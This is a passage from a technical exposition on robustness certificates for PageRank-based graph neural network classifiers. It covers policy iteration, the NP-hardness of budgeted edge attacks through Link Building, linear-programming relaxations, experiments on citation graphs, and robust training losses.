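To see this, let $C$ be the sum of the differences $\bar x_i - x_j$ over the node's outgoing edges in the original graph. Each flip changes the sum by that flip's score, whether it adds or deletes an edge. With the flips in $S$, the sum is therefore $C$ plus the total score of $S$, and by the definition of the mean it also equals $d_S(\bar x_i - \bar x_i(S))$. With the flips in $W$, the sum is zero because differences from a mean cancel out, so $C$ is minus the total score of $W$. Substituting this for $C$ gives the formula.

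When the run ends, $W$ contains the best-scoring flips that the budget allows, so no permitted $S$ has a higher total. The right-hand side is therefore zero or negative, and no permitted $S$ can bring the mean $\bar x_i(S)$ below $\bar x_i$.

That covers a single step from a single node, with $x$ held fixed. In reality, changing the graph changes $x$ everywhere. Let $x'$ be the values on some other permitted graph $G'$. Since no node can lower its mean by switching to its edges in $G'$,

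$$x_i \le h_i + \alpha \cdot (\text{mean of } x \text{ over } i\text{'s out-neighbours in } G').$$

The values $x'$ satisfy the same relation with an equals sign. Subtracting gives

$$x'_i - x_i \ge \alpha \cdot (\text{mean of } x'-x \text{ over } i\text{'s out-neighbours in } G').$$

Let $\delta$ be the smallest value of $x'-x$ over all nodes. At the node where it occurs, the mean on the right is at least $\delta$, so $\delta \ge \alpha\delta$. Because $\alpha < 1$, this implies $\delta \ge 0$. So no node has a lower $x$ on $G'$, and therefore no node has a lower margin.

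The same reasoning in reverse shows that the algorithm makes progress. Whenever a new selection has a higher total score than the old one, the formula implies that the node's mean falls, so no node's $x$ rises. The algorithm therefore never returns to a graph it has improved on, and it must stop because there are finitely many graphs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives this argument for policy iteration in general.

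### How many rounds it takes

Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the algorithm finds the optimum in a number of steps "independent of the size of the graph", and Bojchevski repeats the claim in the dissertation. Their proof supports only a weaker claim, that the running time is weakly polynomial and depends on the number of fragile edges. "Weakly" means the bound also depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

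The proof cites Hollanders and colleagues, whose theorem is different again. For a fixed chance of jumping, they bound the number of rounds by a constant times

$$\frac{n^2 \log(n\delta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $\delta$ here is the number of bits needed to write the problem down. This bound grows with the graph. That the number of rounds is polynomial in the number $f$ of fragile edges is only their conjecture. The best bound they knew in terms of $f$ alone was of order $2^f/f$. It comes from a result that Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, had first presented in 1999. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014) later tightened the general bound for problems with more than two actions per state, but it is still exponential in the number of states.

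Value iteration is a simpler method that never solves the linear system. It repeatedly replaces each $x_i$ by $h_i$ plus $\alpha$ times the lowest mean that node $i$ can reach. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.85$, about fourteen rounds gain one decimal place. Fercoq and colleagues point out that this rate does not depend on the number of nodes. Policy iteration is at least as fast if every round picks the best action at every node. Finding the exact optimum, rather than reaching a given precision, can take longer, because the best graph and the runner-up may differ by very little, and larger graphs have more near-optimal alternatives.

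Even this comparison doesn't quite fit the algorithm with local budgets, because the algorithm doesn't always pick the best action. In round 1 of the example, it added 1→4 although deleting 1→2 would have lowered the mean further. Fixing this takes little extra computation. The algorithm can keep $x$ fixed, recompute the node's mean with the new selection, and score the flips again until the selection stops changing. In the example, this leads to the deletion within round 1 and saves a linear solve.

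The result is exact once the run stops, however many rounds it took. Even before then, a negative margin proves that an attack exists, because every graph the run visits is permitted. To certify a node early, let $g$ be the largest amount by which any node could still lower its mean. Repeating the last step of the optimality argument with this extra term shows that no margin can fall by more than $\alpha g$. In round 2 of the example, node 1 could still lower its mean by 0.333, so its margin could not fall below $0.244 - 0.5 \times 0.333 \approx 0.078$. This bound is positive, so node 1 was already certified before round 3.

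The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. Hollanders and colleagues generated more than 200 million small random graphs with 3 to 10 fragile edges, and the number of rounds never exceeded the number of fragile edges. Larger graphs always took fewer than eight rounds. These tests had no local budgets, but Bojchevski and Günnemann used local budgets and also needed only a few rounds.

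### One run for every target

The optimality argument does not depend on the target node. The final graph gives every node its lowest possible $x$ at the same time, so it is the worst graph for every target. The walker's starting point determines how often each node's edges matter, but not which edges are best for the attacker.

A run does depend on the two classes, since they determine $h$. In the example, nodes 1 and 2 have the predicted class $y$, while nodes 3 and 4 have the predicted class $c$. The run above therefore settles nodes 1 and 2. For nodes 3 and 4, the classes swap roles and every entry of $h$ changes sign. Both flips then have negative scores in round 1, so the original graph is already the worst one. Two runs per budget cover the whole graph:

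| Node | Predicted class | Original margin | Worst case, one change | Worst case, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y$ | 0.633 | 0.133 | −0.2 |
| 2 | $y$ | 1.317 | 1.067 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $c$ | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 4 | $c$ | 1.183 | 1.183 | 1.183 |

Node 3 starts with the smallest margin of the four, but changing these two edges cannot reduce it. A small margin on the original graph is weak evidence about a node's robustness unless we know which edges the attacker controls.

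With $K$ classes, Bojchevski and Günnemann count $K \times K$ runs for the whole graph, or $K(K-1)$ without the pairs in which a class is its own rival. Cora-ML has seven classes and 2,995 nodes, so 42 runs are enough, whereas a separate run for every node and every rival class would take 17,970. Each run returns the values of $x$ on its worst graph, and multiplying them by $1-\alpha$ gives every node's margin.

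This efficiency depends on the budgets being local. A change at one node doesn't reduce the budget at any other, so the attacker never has to decide where a change would do the most damage to a particular target. Local budgets also make the attacker very powerful. On Cora-ML, even a budget of one change per node allows up to 2,995 changes in a graph with 8,416 edges.

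## Adding a limit on total edits: hardness and a linear relaxation

A global budget $B$ rules out attacks that change edges at almost every node, but the fast method for computing the exact certificate no longer applies, because the attacker must now divide a shared budget among the nodes and the best division depends on the target.

This example again uses the four-node graph with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 3→1 and 4→1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = (0.7,\, 2,\, -1,\, -3)$. This time the attacker can add 1→4 and 2→4, and all the existing edges are fixed.

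| Change | Margin of node 1 | Margin of node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.633 | 1.317 |
| add 1→4 | 0.244 | 1.122 |
| add 2→4 | 0.488 | 0.808 |
| add both | 0.157 | 0.684 |

If each node has a local budget of one, the attacker adds both 1→4 and 2→4, which is the worst case for both targets, nodes 1 and 2. If the whole graph has a budget of one, the attacker can add only one of these edges, and the worst choice is 1→4 for node 1 but 2→4 for node 2. No single graph is then the worst for both, so each target needs its own optimisation.

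### Link Building

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem is hard by showing that an older problem, Link Building, is a special case of it. Given a directed graph, a node $v$ and a number $k$, the task in Link Building is to choose $k$ nodes to link to $v$ so as to maximise $v$'s ordinary PageRank. In certificate terms, the fragile edges are the missing links to $v$, and the global budget is $k$. Each node has at most one fragile edge, so the difficulty comes entirely from the global budget.

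The effect of a new link depends on which other links are added. Olsen (2009), in *Link Building*, gives an example with eight nodes in which node 1 starts with a PageRank of 0.272. New links from the two most popular candidates, nodes 6 and 7, raise it to 0.367. Links from nodes 4 and 6 raise it to 0.375, although node 4 is less popular than node 7. Nodes 6 and 7 are close to each other, and node 7 is close to node 1, so their links partly duplicate each other's effect. Olsen also constructs graphs in which, with $\alpha = 0.85$, the best set of $k$ links gives a PageRank almost 14 times as high as the $k$ links that are best individually.

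Olsen proved the hardness result in *Maximizing PageRank with New Backlinks* (2010), and the dissertation contains the full argument. It starts from the independent set problem, which asks whether an undirected graph has $k$ nodes with no edge between any two of them. This is NP-complete even if every node has exactly three neighbours. The reduction turns such a graph, whose nodes all have $d$ neighbours, into a Link Building problem:

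1. Replace each undirected edge by two links, one in each direction.
2. Add a large group of nodes that all link to one another, and let every original node link to all of them. Forbid new links from this group to the page to be promoted.
3. Add that page, $v$, and a partner page. The two link only to each other.

All the original nodes now have the same PageRank and the same number of outgoing links, so each is an equally good source for a single new link. Two neighbours are a worse pair of sources than two nodes that are not neighbours. Once $u$ links to $v$, some walkers who would have moved from $u$ to its neighbour go to $v$ instead, and they cannot return to the original nodes before their next jump. The neighbour therefore receives fewer visits, and its link to $v$ adds less to $v$'s PageRank. With a large enough group in step 2, the best $k$ links always come from an independent set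 if one of size $k$ exists, so solving Link Building would find that set.

Olsen's main version uses repeated links between the same two nodes, which the certificate's graphs do not allow. The version above avoids repeated links but forbids some new links. Leaving those forbidden links out of the fragile set imposes the same restriction in the certificate.

Link Building also differs from certification in that its walker jumps to a random node rather than back to the target. To reproduce the random jump, we add a node $a$ that links to every other node and has no incoming links, and make it the target. A walker who starts at $a$ reaches a random node after one step, so $\pi(a)_v$ is exactly $\alpha$ times $v$'s ordinary PageRank in the graph without $a$. We set $h$ to a number $\theta$ at every node except $v$, where it is $\theta - 1$. Since the entries of $\pi(a)$ add up to one, the margin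 is $\theta - \pi(a)_v$, and $a$ is robust exactly when no $k$ new links can raise $\pi(a)_v$ to $\theta$. Even deciding whether a node is robust is therefore as hard as Link Building.

### What the hardness rules out

Three statements follow, and they differ in strength.

The problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

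It also has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) unless P = NP. An FPTAS takes any error $\varepsilon$ and finds a solution worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best one, in time polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. In Olsen's construction, a set containing neighbours is worth less than the best independent set by a relative gap of at least $c/(n\,d^6k^9)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $c$ is a constant. Because this gap shrinks only polynomially, an FPTAS could detect it in polynomial time and so solve the independent set problem.

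Cruder approximations remain possible. Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk (2012), in *An approximation algorithm for the link building problem*, give a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is within a constant factor of the optimum. For the greedy method in Olsen's dissertation, the factor is about 5.7 at $\alpha = 0.85$. These guarantees are of little use for certification, which depends on the sign of the margin. The margin is a difference between positive and negative contributions, so a factor of 5.7 in a PageRank value can easily reverse its sign.

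W[1]-hardness concerns small budgets. Exhaustive search over $B$ changes among $f$ fragile edges takes roughly $f^B$ steps, so the exponent grows with the budget. Some NP-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, which means an algorithm can solve them in time $g(k)\,n^c$, where $g$ can be any function of the parameter $k$ but the exponent $c$ is fixed. Olsen mentions the problem of finding $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph, which researchers had solved for large graphs with $k = 400$. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding an independent set of size $k$, for which no such algorithm is known. The reduction keeps $k$ unchanged, so an algorithm of this kind for certificates with global budget $B$ would also give one for independent sets.

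### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Part of the case against fast algorithms rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. It held that any algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes only

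$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler one.

Olsen's reduction does not use the hypothesis, so the certificate problem is still NP-hard and W[1]-hard. The result on approximation schemes assumes only that P and NP differ, which the new algorithm does not settle.

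The refutation removes the proof of a precise lower bound on running time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recalls that the hypothesis implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$, meaning $k$ nodes with an edge between every pair, in time $g(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, which made exhaustive search essentially optimal. An independent set is a clique in the complementary graph, so the same bound applied to independent sets and, through the reduction, to Link Building and to certificates with a global budget. One argument that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable also fails, because it relied on this bound to rule out a running time of $g(k)\,n^c$.

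None of this produces a faster certificate. Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the certificate problem would also mean expressing the solution of a linear system in logical clauses, which would probably add too many variables as well. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some $c$ between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$.

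### An extra node for every fragile edge

Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore settle for a lower bound on the worst-case margin. They first rewrite the problem so that each fragile edge can be switched on or off separately, then add the budgets, and finally relax the only nonlinear part.

The switches come from a construction similar to the one used for the PageRank of a single page. For each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$, an auxiliary node stands between its endpoints. Let $d_i$ be the number of outgoing edges node $i$ would have with all its fragile edges on. At node $i$ the walker picks one of these $d_i$ edges at random:

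- A fixed edge works as before. The walker follows it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to the target.
- A fragile edge leads to its auxiliary node. If the switch is on, the walker continues to $j$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps.
- If the switch is off, the walker returns to $i$ with certainty and picks again. The reward $h_i$ from the previous visit is cancelled, so the detour earns nothing.

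The walker ends up choosing evenly among the edges that are on, exactly as in the changed graph. (The caption of the paper's diagram has the two actions the wrong way round.)

### Counting the changes

This Markov decision process translates into a linear program. Its main variables are visit rates. Let $u_v$ be the rate at which the walker visits node $v$ in the auxiliary graph, including returns from edges that are off. The paper writes $x_v$, but $x$ already stands for expected rewards above. Let $u^{\text{on}}_{ij}$ and $u^{\text{off}}_{ij}$ be the rates at which the walker uses the two actions of the fragile edge from $i$ to $j$. For target $t$, the program minimises the margin

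$$\sum_v u_v h_v \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F} u^{\text{off}}_{ij}\,h_i .$$

The second sum removes the rewards for repeated visits. The first constraint balances the traffic at every node $v$:

$$u_v = (1-\alpha)\,[v=t] + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(i,v)\in\mathcal E_f}\!\frac{u_i}{d_i} + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(i,v)\in\mathcal F}\! u^{\text{on}}_{iv} + \!\!\sum_{(v,j)\in\mathcal F}\! u^{\text{off}}_{vj}.$$

Visits to $v$ come from jumps if $v$ is the target, from fixed edges, from fragile edges that are on, and from $v$'s own fragile edges that are off. The bracket $[v=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. The second constraint divides the traffic on each fragile edge between its two actions:

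$$u^{\text{on}}_{ij}+u^{\text{off}}_{ij} = \frac{u_i}{d_i}, \qquad u^{\text{on}}_{ij},\,u^{\text{off}}_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Without budgets, the program has $2|\mathcal V| + 3|\mathcal F|$ variables and constraints in total, where $\mathcal V$ is the set of nodes. For Cora-ML with every edge fragile, that is about 31,000, which a standard solver can easily handle. The size of a program built on the original graph would grow exponentially with the number of fragile edges.

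To add the budgets, write $u^{\text{ch}}_{ij}$ for the traffic on the action that changes the graph. This is $u^{\text{off}}_{ij}$ if the original graph has the edge and $u^{\text{on}}_{ij}$ if it does not. The local budget is then

$$\sum_{(v,j)\in\mathcal F} u^{\text{ch}}_{vj} \;\le\; b_v\,\frac{u_v}{d_v} \qquad\text{for every node } v.$$

If an edge at $v$ is fully changed, its $u^{\text{ch}}$ equals $u_v/d_v$. Both sides of the inequality contain this factor, so the inequality counts whole edges even though the variables measure traffic.

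The trick fails for a global budget. Changed edges at different nodes carry different amounts of traffic, and those amounts are themselves unknown. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore give each fragile edge two counters, $\beta^{\text{on}}_{ij}$ and $\beta^{\text{off}}_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They require

$$u^{\text{off}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\text{on}}_{ij} = 0, \qquad u^{\text{on}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\text{off}}_{ij} = 0, \qquad \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F}\beta^{\text{ch}}_{ij}\le B,$$

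where $\beta^{\text{ch}}$ again refers to the action that changes the graph. Any traffic through "off" forces $\beta^{\text{on}}$ to 0 and so $\beta^{\text{off}}$ to 1, however small the traffic is. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so an edge cannot be partly on. At a node the walker never visits, the counters are free and changes cost nothing, but such changes do not affect the target either.

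The result is a quadratically constrained linear program, which has a linear objective and some constraints containing products of two variables. It gives the exact worst-case margin when local and global budgets both apply. The products make it non-convex, and it is as hard to solve as the original problem.

### From products to one linear constraint

The reformulation-linearisation technique replaces products with linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies. Suppose $p$ lies between 0 and $P$, and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $(P-p)(1-q)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

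$$pq \;\ge\; p + Pq - P.$$

Let $U_i$ be an upper bound on $u_i$ (the paper's $\overline{x_i}$). Since $u^{\text{off}}_{ij}$ cannot exceed $u_i/d_i$, it is at most $U_i/d_i$. Putting $p = u^{\text{off}}_{ij}$, $P = U_i/d_i$ and $q = \beta^{\text{on}}_{ij}$, and using the fact that their product is zero, gives

$$\frac{d_i}{U_i}\,u^{\text{off}}_{ij} \;\le\; 1-\beta^{\text{on}}_{ij} \;=\; \beta^{\text{off}}_{ij}.$$

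The same step for the other product gives $\frac{d_i}{U_i}u^{\text{on}}_{ij}\le\beta^{\text{on}}_{ij}$. The technique produces three more inequalities for each product, but here they hold automatically. Each counter is thus at least as large as a multiple of the traffic, and the budget on the counters becomes a budget on traffic:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F} \frac{d_i}{U_i}\,u^{\text{ch}}_{ij} \;\le\; B.$$

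The counters no longer appear, and this single inequality replaces all the quadratic constraints and the sum over counters. The result is a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

The inequality undercounts edge changes. If an edge at node $i$ is changed completely, $u^{\text{ch}}_{ij}$ equals $u_i/d_i$, so the edge counts as $u_i/U_i$ of a change, which is less than one unless the walker visits node $i$ as often as the upper bound $U_i$ allows.

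Bojchevski and Günnemann show that semidefinite programming, a common alternative for quadratic constraints, does not help here. It collects the variables in a vector $y$, replaces each product $y_iy_j$ with an entry $Y_{ij}$ of a matrix, and requires $Y - yy^\top$ to be positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalues). The program contains no squares, so the diagonal entries $Y_{ii}$ have no upper limit. Making them large enough satisfies the requirement for any choice of the other variables. The counters can then show zero changes even when the attacker makes every change the local budgets allow.

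### Two ways to bound the visits

Smaller bounds $U_v$ make each change count more towards the limit on total edits and tighten the relaxation. But a bound that is too small excludes permitted graphs, which invalidates the guarantee.

The quicker of the two methods uses the relation between visit rates and PageRank. If $k_v$ of the $d_v$ edges at $v$ are off, then

$$\pi(t)_v = \left(1-\frac{k_v}{d_v}\right)u_v ,$$

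because the walker returns at once from those edges and only the remaining picks are real visits. So $u_v$ is the PageRank of $v$ divided by the share of its edges that are on. PageRank is at most 1, and the share is smallest when every fragile edge is off. This gives $U_v = d_v$ divided by the number of fixed edges at $v$, provided that $v$ has at least one. The bound requires almost no computation, but it can be very loose. Consider a node with PageRank 0.01 and six edges in the changed graph, one of them fixed. Each change there counts as only $0.01 \times \tfrac16$, or one six-hundredth of a change.

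The tighter method uses policy iteration with local budgets only. For each node $v$, it sets the reward to 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere and finds the graph that maximises the total reward. One run per node is enough for all targets. The paper uses the resulting value as the bound on $u_v$, but this value is $v$'s maximum PageRank, and $u_v$ is larger than $v$'s PageRank whenever some edges at $v$ are off. Dividing the maximum PageRank by the smallest share of $v$'s edges that the local budget allows to be on gives a valid bound.

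The difference can produce a false certificate. The attacker in the previous section can delete 1→2 and add 1→4. Node 1's PageRank is $\tfrac23$ whatever the attacker does, because every other node links straight back to it. But if 1→2 and 1→4 are both off, only one of node 1's three possible edges is on, so $u_1 = \tfrac23 \div \tfrac13 = 2$. If $h_1$ were 0.45 instead of 0.7 and the global budget were one, deleting 1→2 would lower node 1's margin to −0.033 and change its prediction. With $U_1 = \tfrac23$, the relaxed program would count that deletion as three changes and exclude it. The program's optimum would be 0.078, which would certify node 1 even though it is vulnerable.

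### A robust node that goes uncertified

Even with a valid bound, the relaxation can fail to certify a robust node. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.7 again, node 1 has a local budget of two, and the whole graph has a budget of one. The true worst case is the deletion of 1→2, which leaves a margin of 0.133, so node 1 is robust. The smallest valid bound is $U_1 = 2$, since the deletion brings $u_1$ to exactly 2.

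| Changes made | Edges on, out of 3 | Visit rate $u_1$ | Changes as counted | Margin of node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.633 |
| add 1→4 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.244 |
| delete 1→2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.133 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

The relaxed program counts the deletion correctly when it is the only change. When the attacker also adds 1→4, the walker returns to node 1 less often, $u_1$ falls to 1, and each change counts as one half. Both changes then fit within a budget of one, so the program returns −0.2 and leaves node 1 undecided. The quick bound, $U_1 = 3$, gives the same result.

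Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest following a negative result by applying the edge choices from the relaxed optimum and checking whether the prediction changes. In this example it does, but the resulting graph contains two edge changes, which exceeds the budget, so it is not a permitted attack. A changed prediction proves vulnerability only if the edge changes are also within the budget.

In this example, lowering the local budget from two to one solves the problem. This does not change the permitted set, because a global budget of one already limits each node to one change. The local constraint counts edges at a single node exactly, and with the lower local budget the program returns 0.133, the true worst case.

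The remedy fails when the changes are at different nodes. In the example at the start of this section, where the attacker can add 1→4 and 2→4, the smallest valid bounds for target 1 are $U_1 = 1$ and $U_2 = \tfrac13$. With both edges added, the addition at node 1 counts as 0.65 of a change and the one at node 2 as 0.32. The total is 0.97, so the program allows both under a global budget of one. It returns a margin of 0.157, although the true worst case is 0.244. This margin still certifies node 1, but it is the same as with local budgets alone.

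In both examples each edge is fully on or fully off, so the error comes from letting the counters take fractional values. If the counters had to be 0 or 1, the inequalities $\frac{d_i}{U_i}u^{\text{off}}_{ij}\le\beta^{\text{off}}_{ij}$ and $\frac{d_i}{U_i}u^{\text{on}}_{ij}\le\beta^{\text{on}}_{ij}$ would force each edge to be on or off and count every change in full. The program would then be an exact mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can handle on small graphs but which may take exponential time. Olsen used programs of this type to solve Link Building exactly for small graphs and small $k$.

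## Measured robustness of PageRank-based classifiers and training to improve it

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their certificates in 2019 on three citation graphs, keeping only the largest connected part of each.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Nodes in largest part | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | 2,810 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 2,110 | 3,703 | 6 |
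| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 19,717 | 500 | 3 |

They report 7,336 edges for the part of Citeseer they used and 88,648 for the part of PubMed, counting each link once in each direction. Their figure for Cora-ML, 10,138, looks like a mistake, because *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* reports 7,981 links between the same 2,810 nodes, which makes 15,962 directed edges.

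The classifier was π-PPNP with one hidden layer of 64 units and α = 0.85. Training used 20 labelled nodes per class, and the results are averages over five random choices of those nodes. The certificates apply to the predicted class, whether or not it is correct.

### What the attacker could do

One attacker could only delete edges, and the other could also add an edge between any two nodes. Neither could delete the edges of a spanning tree. Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, so its spanning tree has 2,109 edges, which is 57% of the total. On Cora-ML the share was 35%. This makes the deletion-only results look better than they would if the attacker could delete any edge.

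The local budget depended on a node's degree $d_v$ and on an attack strength $s$, which mostly ran from 1 to 10:

$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\; 0).$$

| Attack strength | Local budget | Nodes whose edges are safe | Changes allowed at a node of degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | d − 10 | degree 10 or less | 2 |
| s = 6 | d − 5 | degree 5 or less | 7 |
| s = 10 | d − 1 | degree 1 | 11 |

Bojchevski and Günnemann justify the formula by observing that nodes with many neighbours tend to be harder to attack. According to Gosch and colleagues, most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so under the formula the attacker cannot change any edge that leaves them for any $s$ up to 9. Raising $s$ over that range mainly gives the attacker more freedom at a minority of well-connected nodes. At $s = 10$, a node may lose all but one of its edges. That budget no longer restricts an attacker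 who can only delete edges, because every node already has at least one fixed edge in the spanning tree.

### How many nodes are robust

With local budgets only, the certificate is exact, so every node is either certified or provably vulnerable. Far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete edges. On Citeseer, the plotted shares of robust nodes under deletions stay above roughly 70% even at $s = 10$.

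Edge additions do much more damage than deletions. The 2020 immunization paper certified 48% of nodes on Citeseer and only 13% on Cora-ML against an attacker who can add and delete edges with a budget of $d - 6$ ($s = 5$). More than half of Cora-ML's nodes have no editable edges at this strength, so over a third of all its nodes must be vulnerable through edits to other nodes' edges alone. For example, an attacker can't edit the edges of a node with two neighbours, but if one of those neighbours is a hub, the attacker can add edges from the hub to nodes of another class.

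These shares do not mean that one attack could overturn 87% of the predictions on Cora-ML. In *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023) attacked the whole classifier with the certificate's worst-case graphs, under the same local budgets, and accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 84.8% to 74.4%. A likely reason for the gap is that the certificate allows a different worst-case graph for each pair of classes, while an actual attacker must choose one.

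For the same reason, the share of nodes that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann plotted this share for Citeseer, for edge deletions under a global budget. It fell from about 70%, close to the ordinary accuracy, to about 60% as the budget grew.

π-PPNP was more robust than both of the simpler methods. Feature propagation had nearly the same F1 score on Cora-ML but fewer certified nodes. On PubMed, the F1 scores were 0.78 for π-PPNP, 0.72 for feature propagation and 0.70 for label propagation. Label propagation has an obvious weakness: an unlabelled node has a score difference of zero, so the time the walker spends at its starting point contributes nothing to the margin. The prediction then depends entirely on which labelled nodes the walker can reach, and the attacker can change that.

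### Lower α and like-minded neighbours

Lowering the follow probability α makes the classifier more robust. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 on Citeseer and found that the certified share rose markedly as α fell, while accuracy dropped by at most 0.5%. The walker takes nine steps on average between jumps at α = 0.9 but only one and a half at α = 0.6, so distant edges matter much less at the lower value.

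The four-node graph from the earlier sections shows the effect. When the attacker deletes 1→2 and adds 1→4, the margin of node 1 becomes

$$\frac{0.7 - 2\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is −0.2 at α = 0.5, so the attack succeeds. At α = 0.3 it is 0.077, and the node is robust against both changes. However, lowering α also reduces how much a node's neighbours can correct its classification when its own features are misleading.

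Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend setting α as low as accuracy allows. At α = 0, the classifier uses only the features, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) notes that such networks are infinitely robust to edge changes. A graph classifier is therefore worth certifying only if it is more accurate than a network that uses only the features.

Robustness also depends on the classes of the surrounding nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann measured neighbourhood purity, the fraction of nodes within two steps of a node that belong to its class. On Cora-ML, nodes with high purity had larger worst-case margins for both $s = 1$ and $s = 10$. If nearly all the nodes around a target favour its class, deleting a few edges sends the walker to other nodes that also favour it.

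The later work on protecting nodes is consistent with this. About 70% of the nodes in Cora-ML share a label with their neighbours, but only 25% of the nodes selected for protection by Tao and colleagues' algorithm do, so the nodes most worth protecting tend to lie near the boundaries between classes.

### Adding a global budget

For the combined budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann allowed only edge deletions and certified 150 randomly chosen test nodes. Each target node needs one linear program per rival class, so the 150 nodes need 900 programs. Certifying all of Cora-ML would need 16,860, which would take almost five hours at one second each.

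The global budget raised the certified share considerably. In plots covering budgets up to about 200 changes, the share on Cora-ML ranges from about 40% to more than 80%. On Citeseer it starts at about 80%, and the global budget makes more difference at $s = 10$ than at $s = 6$, where the local budgets already exclude many attacks. With a single draw of 150 nodes, a measured share of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between the curves could be due to sampling error.

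There are two further reasons for caution about the published shares. The relaxed program leaves some nodes undecided, and the shares do not separate these from nodes with a known attack. The shares could also be too high if the experiments used the tighter bound on visits without the correction it needs, because some of the certificates may then be false.

### Running times

With local budgets, policy iteration needed at most about five rounds on sets of up to roughly 10,000 fragile edges. Bojchevski reports times of 0.38 to 5 seconds. At five seconds per run, the 42 runs needed to cover every pair of classes on Cora-ML would take under four minutes. On random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes, the certificate took only a few seconds.

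In tests on random graphs with up to about 200,000 edges, the time to solve the relaxed program grew linearly with the number of edges. The largest graphs took tens of seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores. If the bound against one rival class is negative, the node cannot be certified, so there is no need to solve the programs for the other rival classes.

### Training on the worst-case margin

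A certificate can also guide training if the network's weights can be adjusted to raise the worst-case margin rather than the ordinary one. This requires the gradient of the worst-case margin. That margin comes from optimising over graphs, and changing the weights could change which graph is worst.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 about optimisation problems nested in this way, removes the difficulty. As long as a single graph is the worst, a sufficiently small change in the scores does not alter which one it is. The gradient is therefore the same as if that graph were fixed. On a fixed graph the margin is linear in the first-stage scores $H$, and its coefficients are the PageRank values:

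$$\frac{\partial m^*_{y,c}(t)}{\partial H_{i,y}} = \pi^*(t)_i, \qquad \frac{\partial m^*_{y,c}(t)}{\partial H_{i,c}} = -\pi^*(t)_i.$$

Here $\pi^*(t)$ is the PageRank vector of node $t$ on the worst-case graph, which the certificate has already computed. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient through the scoring network to its weights. With a global budget, the same formula applies to the lower bound, using the optimum of the relaxed program.

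In the four-node example with one permitted change, the worst case for node 1 is deleting 1→2, which makes its PageRank vector $(\tfrac23, 0, \tfrac13, 0)$. Raising node 3's score difference by 0.1 then raises the worst-case margin by 0.033, while raising node 2's has no effect, although node 2 has a weight of $\tfrac16$ on the original graph. Robust training therefore does not rely on support, such as node 2's, that the attacker can cut off. The gradient stays the same until node 3's score difference has risen by 0.5, after which adding 1→4 becomes the worse attack.

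Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two loss functions, both applied to the labelled training nodes with their true classes. The first, robust cross-entropy, replaces the ordinary margins in the usual classification loss with worst-case margins. For one node it equals

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\ne y} e^{-m^*_{y,c}}\Bigr).$$

This loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the margins up even when the node is already safe, which can make the network overconfident. The alternative keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss and adds a penalty, called a hinge loss, only while a worst-case margin is below a chosen value $M$:

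$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CEM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \sum_{c\ne y}\max\bigl(0,\; M-m^*_{y,c}\bigr).$$

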